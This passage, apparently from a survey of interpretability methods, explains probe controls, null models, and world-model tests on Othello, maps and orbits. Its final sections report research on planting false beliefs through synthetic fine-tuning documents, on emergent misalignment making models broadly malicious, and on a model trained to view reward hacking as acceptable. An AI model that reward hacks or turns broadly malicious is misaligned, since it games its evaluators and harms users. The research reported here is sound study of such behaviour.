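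Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that is not a transformer. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network could have reached most of its score by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely changed its accuracy on the real tags and raised its selectivity to 16.6.

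Linear probes are therefore safer, but they can memorise too, since one reached 71.2% accuracy on random tags. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on the identity of the word because it is easier to read from that layer.

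Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. For politics, one could assign the random labels to authors. In the earlier example of 200 tweets from each of 500 politicians, the researcher would toss a coin for each politician and label all their tweets with the resulting "party". If tweets by the same politician are in both the training and the test set, a probe might score 93% on the real parties and 85% on the random ones, so it could have achieved most of its accuracy by recognising politicians. If the researcher holds out whole politicians, the random-party score has to be about 50%, because nothing in the training data predicts a new coin toss. The control then adds little, since the split already prevents the probe from gaining anything by memorising politicians. For the same reason, the shuffled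 scores in Kim and colleagues' study of Congress could test for luck but not for memorisation.

### Random labels can be easy to learn

Control tasks rely on the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found evidence against this. They put a sequence of trained vectors in front of the text so that GPT-2 would output the tag, instead of training a separate classifier to do it. They compared this method with two ordinary probes, on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

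| | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2, prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 |
| Trained GPT-2, neural network | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 |
| Trained GPT-2, linear | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 |
| Random GPT-2, prompting | 13.14% | 7.66% | 5.48 |
| Random GPT-2, neural network | 47.89% | 45.71% | 2.18 |
| Random GPT-2, linear | 38.84% | 35.76% | 3.08 |

On the random model, prompting did barely better than always giving the most common tag, which scores 12.58% on the real tags and 6.58% on the random ones. It can't learn the task without a trained model, so the 74.48% must depend on something in GPT-2's trained representations as well as on the probe. Prompting still has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained model, so by that measure it is the worst probe.

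Probes that learn random labels are probably relying on the identity of the word. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to recover the current token from activations, and the probes were highly accurate in the earliest layers. If a probe can easily tell which word an activation came from, it can also easily learn any labels attached to words, including random ones. Low selectivity can thus mean that the probe is too flexible, or that word identity is very accessible at that layer. Selectivity comparisons are cleanest between two probes on the same activations, because a difference between layers or models could come from either cause.

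### Description length

Accuracy doesn't measure how much effort a probe needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that includes it. Suppose two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the true label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make the message shorter.

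In the online version of the method, the sender transmits a first block of labels without any predictions. Both people then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and p_i is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to all the labels in the next one.

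Suppose that there are 100 labels, each left or right, sent in blocks of 10, 40 and 50. The first block takes 10 bits. If the probe then gives each true label in the second block a probability of 0.8, that block takes 12.9 bits. If the retrained probe gives each true label in the last block a probability of 0.9, that block takes 7.6 bits, and the total is 30.5. Now suppose that each author's label is set by a coin toss and that authors recur in the data. The first 10 labels might not help predict the next 40, which would then take 40 bits. After 50 labels, the probe may have memorised enough authors to reach 0.9 as well, and the total is 57.6 bits. Both probes are equally accurate in the end, but the random labels need a message almost twice as long.

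The variational version charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σ_j log₂ p(y_j | x_j)]

Here y_j is the label of activation x_j, α is a distribution over weights that both people agreed on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The first term measures how far β is from α, so it is large for a probe that needs many precise weights. The second is the average code length of the labels given weights drawn from β.

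Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a larger neural network as the probe. At the embedding layer, the probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so its selectivity was negative. But the description length was shorter for the real tags, at 163,000 bits compared with 267,000 for the random ones in the variational version. The online version gave a similar gap. Across ten probe designs, accuracy at this layer was higher on the random tags in eight, while description length was always shorter for the real ones.

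They also replaced ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random ones. On a second tagging dataset, accuracy at the first layer above the embeddings fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%. The variational description length rose from 209,000 bits to 273,000, compared with 483,000 for the embeddings alone. Most of the improvement over the embeddings therefore came from untrained layers. Even random weights mix information from neighbouring words into each position, which helps a probe distinguish nouns from verbs.

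Description length is a better measure of how strong a regularity is, but it doesn't show where the regularity came from. If the left-wing passages all contain "tax the rich", a probe will learn the labels quickly from any activations that preserve the words, and the description length will be short.

### What the words alone give away

The direct test is to train a classifier on the text alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the usual method. The researcher converts each text into a list of TF-IDF scores, one for each vocabulary word. A word's score is how often it occurs in the text, reduced if most texts contain it. The researcher then fits a logistic regression to these lists, as one would fit a probe to activations.

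Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, used such a baseline in a study of emotions. They ran 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions, through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For each layer, they averaged the activations over each description and trained a logistic-regression probe to predict the emotion.

| | Accuracy on held-out texts |
|---|---|
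| Chance | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on token embeddings | 54.5% |
| Word counts | 54.6% |
| Best probe (layer 11) | 63.6% |

The best probe, at layer 11, scores 53.6 points above chance and more than 50 above the shuffled-label control. Word counts already account for 44.6 of the 53.6 points, so the activations add only 9. The shuffled-label control confirms that the procedure doesn't beat chance when there is nothing to learn, but it can't show whether the probe relies on the words, because shuffling also breaks the link between labels and words.

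The probe on the token embeddings did almost exactly as well as word counts. This makes sense because the average of a text's token embeddings depends only on which tokens it contains and how often, so the two classifiers have much the same information. The extra 9 points must come from what the layers do with those tokens, such as combining them in context. With 800 test texts, a gap that large is unlikely to be luck.

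The probe's gain over word counts varied between pairs of emotions. It beat them by 10.5 points for furious and grateful and by 8.7 for devastated and sad, but lost by 1.1 points for afraid and terrified. Similarly, in a map of political positions, a model's activations might add a lot to what word counts show when two positions are far apart and nothing when they are close, and an average over all pairs would hide this.

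Some concepts are much easier than emotions to detect from words alone. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts reached an AUC of 0.90–0.98 at detecting toxic text and attempts to get round a model's safety rules, both of which have a distinctive vocabulary. They did worse on sentiment, where phrases like "not bad" make word counts misleading. The text classifier also needs at least as many training labels as the probe, or the comparison will make the model look better than it is. For toxicity, the word-count classifier's AUC rose from 0.836 with 500 labelled texts to 0.904 with about 5,000. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compared four text-only inputs for recognising unsafe prompts, and short sequences of characters did better than whole words. A separate text encoder, which Gilg and colleagues used as their baseline, is harder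 to beat because it can also use synonyms and word order.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tests whether a model's activations before it starts to answer predict that the answer will be right. Easy questions tend to be about old events and hard ones about events after the model's training data ends, so a probe could succeed by detecting that a question mentions 2025. Kazei therefore reports each probe's margin over the best of four text-only baselines. For Qwen3-1.7B, the activations did 2.4 points better than the best baseline on all 784 questions and 2.5 points worse on obscure questions about earlier events, with both differences within the noise. But they added 7.4 points when the probe had to distinguish refusals from wrong answers, and for Llama 3.2 3B they added 21–25 points at predicting correct answers on two other sets of questions.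 A text baseline can therefore show which models and which properties a probing result holds for.

### Searching many layers and heads

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. Brain scans contain so many measurements that some will match any pattern by chance, and the standard analysis at the time didn't correct for this.

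*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect in a version of the language model BERT with random weights. The experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network, then searched the principal components of each layer's activations for ones that correlated with whether the review was positive. Several correlations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, although the network had learned nothing. The experiment deliberately omitted any correction for multiple comparisons, and these weak correlations would probably not survive one.

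The same thing can happen in a search for political heads. If none of the 1,024 heads in a model carries any information about ideology, about 51 will pass a 5% threshold by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.00005. Another is to run the whole search on the control as well. Kim and colleagues did this in their shuffled-label check, where they reported the best result among all the heads for the shuffled scores as well as the real ones.

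Choosing the best layer also inflates a probe's margin over text baselines. Kazei compares the best of 29 layers with the best of only four baselines, and warns that the margin would be slightly positive even if the activations added nothing. Bollepally and colleagues avoided this by choosing the layer through cross-validation on the training texts and using the test texts only once. Their probe's accuracy fell from 65.6% in cross-validation to 63.6% on the test texts, perhaps partly because luck had helped the chosen layer score best in cross-validation.

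### Random networks as null models

Correcting for the search would not have been enough in some of the harder cases in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, where probes on random networks did far better than chance. The proposed remedy is a null model, a comparison system known to lack the structure in question. The researcher gives the same network new random weights, repeats the entire analysis, and does this B times. If T is the probe's score on the trained network, the p-value is

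p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks scores as high as the trained one, p = 1/101, or about 0.01. If four do, p = 5/101, or just under 0.05. Even 20 random networks can give p = 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test takes fairly little compute. To correct for a search over layers, the researcher can use the trained network's best layer score as T and compare it with the best layer score of each random network.

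The paper applied this test to sentiment, using 1,000 film-review sentences and 100 random versions of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model easily beat random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers.

A network with random weights still gives each word its own vector, so averaging over a sentence preserves a lot of information about which words it contains. The random networks were therefore close to a word-count baseline, which can predict sentiment well from words like "awful" and "superb". BERT's failure to beat them with 1,000 sentences doesn't prove that it represents nothing about sentiment beyond which words are present. But a researcher who reported only the advantage over guessing would have credited the trained layers with information that was already in the words.

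For part-of-speech tags, only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat the baseline of always giving the most common tag. The paper stresses that the other layers still contain this information. Much of it is available from the tokens and survives a pass through random layers, so the trained network's contribution is the increase over the random networks.

The paper divides errors in interpretability results into four kinds. Estimation error covers results that change with the random seed or the sample, and uncorrected searches. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a researcher looks for a single direction but the model arranges the concept in a circle. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. For example, "the probe measures ideology" and "the probe measures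 party" may both fit the same data on Congress. The fourth kind is a mismatch between the measurement and the claim, such as reporting that a concept can be decoded as if this showed that the network computes it. Ordinary statistics can handle estimation error, and null models much of the mismatch. The paper considers non-identifiability the deepest of the four, because more data of the same kind doesn't remove it.

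The choice of null model also matters. Randomising the weights of every layer but keeping the trained embeddings shows what the layers add, while randomising the embeddings too shows what training adds as a whole. The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random, which is a useful check on claims about individual neurons. But a linear probe with the usual L2 penalty will do equally well when trained on the rotated activations, so rotation can't reveal a problem with such a probe.

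### Maps of space and time

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) makes the best-known claim to which the random-network test has been applied. Gurnee and Tegmark collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, along with smaller regions, historical figures, works of art and news headlines. They ran each one through Llama-2 models, recorded the residual stream at its last token, and used ridge regression to predict latitude and longitude, or a date.

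The probes for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, reached an R² of 0.911 on held-out places, 0.835 on the death years of historical figures, and only 0.359 on places within New York City. Non-linear probes did barely better. Scores rose through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

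They also described how the map might have come from the probe and not the model. Suppose the model represents only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could multiply each country's direction by that country's latitude, about 46 for France and −10 for Brazil, and add up the results. It would put every French town in the middle of France and achieve a high R², even though the model did not represent where France is relative to Brazil. The probe would have learned all the geography from the labels. Similarly, a left–right probe fitted to members of Congress could be adding up features for party membership.

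To test whether the spatial structure came from the model or the probe, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data and checked where the probe put that country's places. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so random guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, leaving the country out raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction relative to other places, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own spatial features and the probe learns to convert them into degrees. They note that the model could instead have features for regions larger than countries.

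*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeated the world-places experiment on Pythia-160m, a model with 160 million parameters. The comparison networks kept its trained embeddings but had random weights in every layer above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. They carry some information about location because parts of names, such as "San" or "burg", are more common in some parts of the world than in others. Random layers reduced the R² to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while the trained layers improved it slightly. In the last layers, the trained model's R² was about 25 standard deviations above that of the random networks.

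The original claim therefore holds in a weaker form. The trained layers add spatial information, beyond reasonable doubt, but in this model they don't add much. The difference is as large as 25 standard deviations mostly because the 100 random networks were so similar to each other, so that figure shows that the difference is real, not that it is large. The retest used a far smaller model than the largest Llama model, so it doesn't show how much of the latter's 0.911 comes from its embeddings. Gurnee and Tegmark's scores rise steadily through the first half of the layers, which suggests that the layers contribute more in larger models.

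### Readable features in untrained networks

Unsupervised methods need null models too. An SAE has no labels to memorise, but it can still pick up structure that the network didn't learn. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. Some of these versions kept the trained embeddings, while others were fully randomised. In a further control, each occurrence of a token got a new random vector, which removed even the identity of the words.

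They scored 100 features per SAE by having a language model describe what each feature responded to, then judge from that description whether the marked tokens in a text were ones that activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control with fresh random vectors scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider in the smaller models.

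These descriptions were accurate. A random network gives each word a consistent vector, so it can produce a feature that is active whenever the word "tax" appears, and such a feature has an accurate, readable description. The trained and random models differed in how abstract their features were. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, while in the random ones it generally stayed lower and did not rise with depth.

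A researcher who finds a feature labelled "conservatism" should check what activates it. If it is active almost only on the word "conservative", a similar feature might appear in an untrained network. If it is also active on arguments for small government that never use the word, it is much more likely to depend on training.

### When the control is only noise

A control is only informative if it could plausibly have succeeded. In *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on BERT's last layer to sort 5,088 words and short phrases from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* into time, space, causality, character and "others". The probe was 94% accurate. As a control, they replaced each activation with random numbers of the same overall spread, and accuracy fell to 47%. They concluded that BERT encodes meaningful narrative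 information.

The gap of 47 points is misleading. "Others" makes up 70.1% of the data, so always answering "Others" would beat the control by 23 points. The control scored so low because the training procedure gave extra weight to rare categories, which makes a probe more likely to predict them even when it has no information.

More importantly, fresh random numbers contain nothing about the text, so no probe could have used them to classify new words. The control therefore shows only that the labels can't be predicted from nothing. It can't rule out that the probe recognises particular words or parts of speech. "He" and "Bennet" nearly always refer to characters and occur in both the training and the test data. About 60% of the character labels are pronouns, and 43% of the space labels are prepositions and similar words. Bei and colleagues acknowledge that their labelling rules tied the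 labels to parts of speech, and they leave to future work a baseline that uses only parts of speech. The control also can't show whether BERT's layers add anything to its embeddings.

The four narrative categories may be less distinct in BERT than the 94% result suggests. When Bei and colleagues grouped the activations for these categories with k-means, the clusters barely matched the categories (adjusted Rand index 0.081). The causality category is also small, with just 25 examples of seven different words, such as "because" and "therefore". The probe found six of the eight causality examples in the test data. It may have had to do more than recognise words, because "for" is labelled as causality in some sentences and not in others, but eight examples are too few to show whether it did.

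A more demanding control would give each distinct word a random vector and use it wherever the word occurs. A probe could succeed on these vectors by recognising words, so any advantage of BERT would have to come from similarities between words or from context. A second control, a BERT with random weights, would also mix in information from neighbouring words. If the probe still did clearly better on the trained model than on these controls, the conclusion about narrative would be much stronger.

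### Matching the control to the doubt

For a left–right probe, the main doubts call for the following comparisons.

| Doubt | Comparison | Reassuring result |
|---|---|---|
| The probe memorised authors | Random labels per author, or whole authors held out | High selectivity, or accuracy that holds for new authors |
| The words reveal the label | Text-only classifier with the same training labels | The probe clearly wins on the same passages |
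| The embeddings already contain the structure | Same probe on the embeddings, and on random layers above them | The trained layers beat both |
| The best head was lucky | Same search on random networks or shuffled labels | The best real head beats the best head of nearly every control |
| The labels taught the probe the scale | A whole party or country left out | The probe puts it in roughly the right place |

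How much a failed comparison matters depends on the claim. The claim that political leaning can be decoded from a layer remains true even if word counts do just as well. But a claim that the model has organised politics in some way requires the trained layers to add something beyond what is in the text. The same is true for maps of many concepts, where the researcher would compare the angles between issues in the trained model with those in its embeddings and in random networks. Hollowell's emotion map included the comparison with embeddings.

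## Trying probes on models whose true structure is known

Controls can show that a probing result depends on the model's training, but not that the probe has found the right structure, because nobody knows what a language model's worldview would look like. For some simpler systems, the true structure is known. The rules of a board game fix the position after every move, so a researcher can compare the probe's output with the actual board. Street maps and planetary orbits allow the same kind of comparison. Fine-tuning allows a partial one, because the researcher chooses which belief to plant, much as Farquhar and colleagues chose which words and opinions to plant in their prompts.

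### A network that saw only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Working out a disc's current colour from a list of moves therefore requires replaying the game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from such lists. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. It started from random weights and never saw a board or the rules. One version learned from championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games, the random-game version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and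 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain the low error rate, because it was still 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with one of the opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. On the network trained on random games, linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% they got wrong on an untrained network. Non-linear probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. They still got about 25% wrong on the untrained network, so their flexibility doesn't account for the improvement. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represented the board, but in an essentially non-linear form.

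To test whether the network used this representation, the researchers adjusted its activations until the non-linear probe's output changed for one square, then let the network finish its prediction. They compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's top N predictions and counted the wrong and missing moves. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The intervention also worked for boards that can't occur in a real game, with an average of 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

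### The same board with different labels

The linear probes had failed because their labels were black and white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The accuracy of linear probes rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% that non-linear probes reached with black and white labels.

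The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe works. Let m be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m × t = 1. If m and t are the coordinates of a point, black discs are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each colour is at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates black from white. A linear probe can therefore read m but not the product m × t, which a non-linear probe can compute.

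The network's internal workings also fit the new labels. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations changed a disc's owner with an average of 0.10 errors, about as good as the earlier, more complicated method. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc with 0.02 errors.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares probe accuracy with a floor, the accuracy that simple features of the input already allow, and a ceiling, the best accuracy that the full input allows. Information about where players had placed discs was enough to explain the linear colour probe's 75% accuracy, so that score need not mean the probe partly succeeded. The probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 92% of the way from floor to ceiling.

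A failed political probe could have the same cause. Suppose a model represents whether the current speaker favours a policy. Whether the policy is left-wing would depend on the speaker's approval and the speaker's side, just as a disc's colour depends on its owner and the turn. A linear probe for "left-wing" could fail on a mixture of speakers even if the model represented their approval as a clear direction. Nanda and colleagues call this danger "projecting our preconceptions". But a researcher who tries enough relabellings will eventually find one that works by luck, so new labels need independent support, as the attention heads and interventions provided for Othello.

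Even in Othello, the network seems to use shortcuts as well as its representation of the board. From about the middle of the game onwards, it often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. But changing the represented board still changed the predictions in these later positions.

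### Accurate routes from an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) got a much less encouraging result with a map of Manhattan. They trained transformers on routes between 4,580 intersections, with each route written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with simulated variations in travel time, and some from random walks. Nearly all of the models' predicted turns were legal, and linear probes identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time, which most probing researchers would count as success.

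A model's ability to produce legal next steps is weak evidence that it has an accurate map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, although it doesn't track the board. Its failure to do so shows only over longer sequences, when columns fill up.

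Their tests therefore compare longer continuations. The compression test uses two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, such as "north, east" and "east, north" on a square grid. The model should allow the same continuations after both. The distinction test uses routes that lead to different situations, where some continuations are legal after only one route. Recall is the share of those continuations that the model also allows after only that route, and precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct.

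| Training routes | Probe for intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with variations | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The compression test is strict. A pair of routes fails if just one of 30 sampled continuations contains a step that the model gives a probability above the cutoff after one route but not after the other. A score of 0.10 therefore doesn't mean that 90% of the map is wrong.

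Two further results suggest that the failures are still serious. The map Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and streets that would have to pass over others. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with errors inserted at random at the model's own error rate, was much closer to the real one. Vafa and colleagues also forced detours by replacing some of the models' turns with other legal ones. Replacing 1% of turns cut the shortest-route model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. For the random-walk model, 97% of routes were still valid with half of the turns replaced.

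These tests use only a model's outputs. A probe shows that the activations contain the current intersection, but the activations may also contain traces of the route, and later layers may rely on those traces. The probe would then be accurate even though the model's outputs at the same intersection depended on the route.

The same tests separated the two versions of Othello-GPT. The random-game version scored 0.98 on compression and the championship version 0.00. Li and colleagues had found a much smaller difference with non-linear probes, whose lowest error rates were 1.7% for the random-game version and 9.4% for the championship version. However, an error rate of 9.4% per square means an average of about six wrong squares per board. Similarly, a probe that reads most of a model's individual political attitudes correctly could still give a badly distorted picture of how those attitudes relate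 to each other.

Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues only 21% of the time. GPT-4 is an old model, but the design is useful for studying worldviews because it tests whether a model treats two descriptions with the same meaning the same way.

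### What a model learns from a few examples

A model that has learned physics should be able to apply it to a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, built a test on this idea, which they call an inductive bias probe. Despite its name, it doesn't read activations. The researcher fine-tunes the model on many small datasets, in each of which the answer depends only on the true state, such as the board position, and then looks at how the model extends the pattern to new inputs. For yes/no answers, the two measures are

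respecting state = P(same answer | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

rescaled so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A model that always answered "yes" would respect the state perfectly but never distinguish one state from another.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, that force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. They used an algorithm to search for a formula that fit the predicted forces. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The algorithm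 found Newton's law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

On Othello, a transformer that had learned to predict moves scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. Vafa and colleagues found that models tended to group different boards that had the same legal next moves, which makes sense for a network trained only to predict the next move.

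The model may still represent the board. In Othello-GPT, linear probes read the board almost perfectly and interventions on it worked. A network that represents both the board and the order of the moves can generalise from either one, and a few dozen or a hundred examples may not be enough to make it use the board. Training on moves also helped a lot on larger tasks. After fine-tuning to judge which player had more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from random weights. The inductive bias test therefore measures whether a structure guides new learning by default, which is a stronger requirement than being decodable or even being used for the original task.

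A later paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), traces the failure on orbits to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Neighbouring bins start with unrelated random vectors, so the model has to learn from scratch that they are close together. A linear probe on the trained model's embeddings recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86, but a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. That R² is similar to Gurnee and Tegmark's best results for places and dates. Apparently, a probe can score this high even when the model's map is too distorted for calculating distances.

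Using continuous coordinates and adding noise to the training inputs solved this problem. The model then fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Kepler did, when given a long history of positions, and developed a representation of Newtonian forces when given only the most recent ones. Kepler's and Newton's methods both predict orbits well, so good predictions alone wouldn't reveal which one a model had learned. Similarly, good predictions of political opinions wouldn't reveal whether a model relies on an organised ideology or on a long list of which opinions go with which kinds of people.

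### Beliefs planted by fine-tuning

Planted beliefs are closer to the problem of worldviews because they involve ordinary language models and ordinary statements. The usual technique is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). A language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and researchers fine-tune another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted claims in Llama 3.3 70B using 40,000 such documents per claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They then tested the claims with two kinds of truth probe.

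Slocum and colleagues' standard probe was a logistic regression trained on unrelated true and false statements. A planted claim passed if the probe classified it as true and the fact it replaced as false. For the adversarial probe, which was much harder to pass, they planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model. They then trained a probe specifically to separate the planted falsehoods from true statements, testing it each time on a topic left out of its training. A claim passed if the probe couldn't detect it. Including planted truths made it harder for the probe to succeed just by recognising that a claim came from synthetic documents.

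| Type of claim | Example | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly passed | All passed |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly passed | 3 of 5 passed |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly passed | Detected |
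| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed | Detected |

Plausible claims about events thus came to look like genuine knowledge, while claims that contradicted basic science did not. But the model may still believe a claim that the adversarial probe detects. Slocum and colleagues examined such a probe with a sparse autoencoder and found that it relied partly on how "normal" a statement seemed. Their synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, which could have affected the activations.

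Passing the standard probe is also weak evidence of belief. Claims that Slocum and colleagues inserted in a persuasive system prompt passed it too, yet the model often abandoned them when challenged. The role-play prompts that Sturgeon and colleagues tested had much less effect. This may be because a prompt that argues for a claim affects the model's truth representation more than a prompt that describes someone who believes it, though the two studies also used different probes.

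Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a model believe claims in its prompt as well as it believes claims it was trained on. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag, so that the model would treat any new fact in the tag as true. They then used a Jacobian lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into the words they make more likely, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. A false fact in the tag brought up these words in the original model, but in the fine-tuned model it brought them up no more than a true fact did. Yet the fine-tuned model gave up its claims under pressure more readily than a model fine-tuned on one specific fact, so the absence of an internal "false" signal doesn't guarantee a firm belief.

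### From single facts to outlooks

A worldview also requires beliefs to affect each other. *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes truth-probe tests of whether a planted fact changed related beliefs. In a 3-billion-parameter model, related beliefs shifted in the expected direction, but so did unrelated ones. In an 8-billion-parameter model, unrelated beliefs mostly stayed stable, but the planted fact didn't always affect related ones. Truth probes can measure these effects on other beliefs, which matter more for a worldview than whether a probe classifies a single claim as true.

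Sturgeon and colleagues came closer to training a whole outlook into a model. They wrote false statements that people such as Darwin would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible ether, and false statements on similar topics that those people would have rejected. They scored statements on a scale where the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on answers written in character raised the scores of the period beliefs by only 0.05. A more intensive method, which trained the model on a description of the character's outlook and on the character's reflections about itself, raised them by 0.124.

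The largest shift came from training unrelated to historical figures. Models fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples tend to become broadly malicious, which is called emergent misalignment. This raised the scores of false statements about historical atrocities, such as denials that they happened, by 0.28. Training can apparently change a model's outlook in ways nobody intended, so a probe that tests only the intended beliefs could miss the largest change.

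Values may be harder to train into a model than facts. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as acceptable. The model then described reward hacking favourably. The documents were meant to keep it from becoming broadly misaligned when it was later trained to reward hack, but it became misaligned anyway. They found that such documents could predictably shape later learning when they introduced new associations, but not when they had to override existing ones. As with the orbit model, the model's earlier answers did not show how it would respond to further training.

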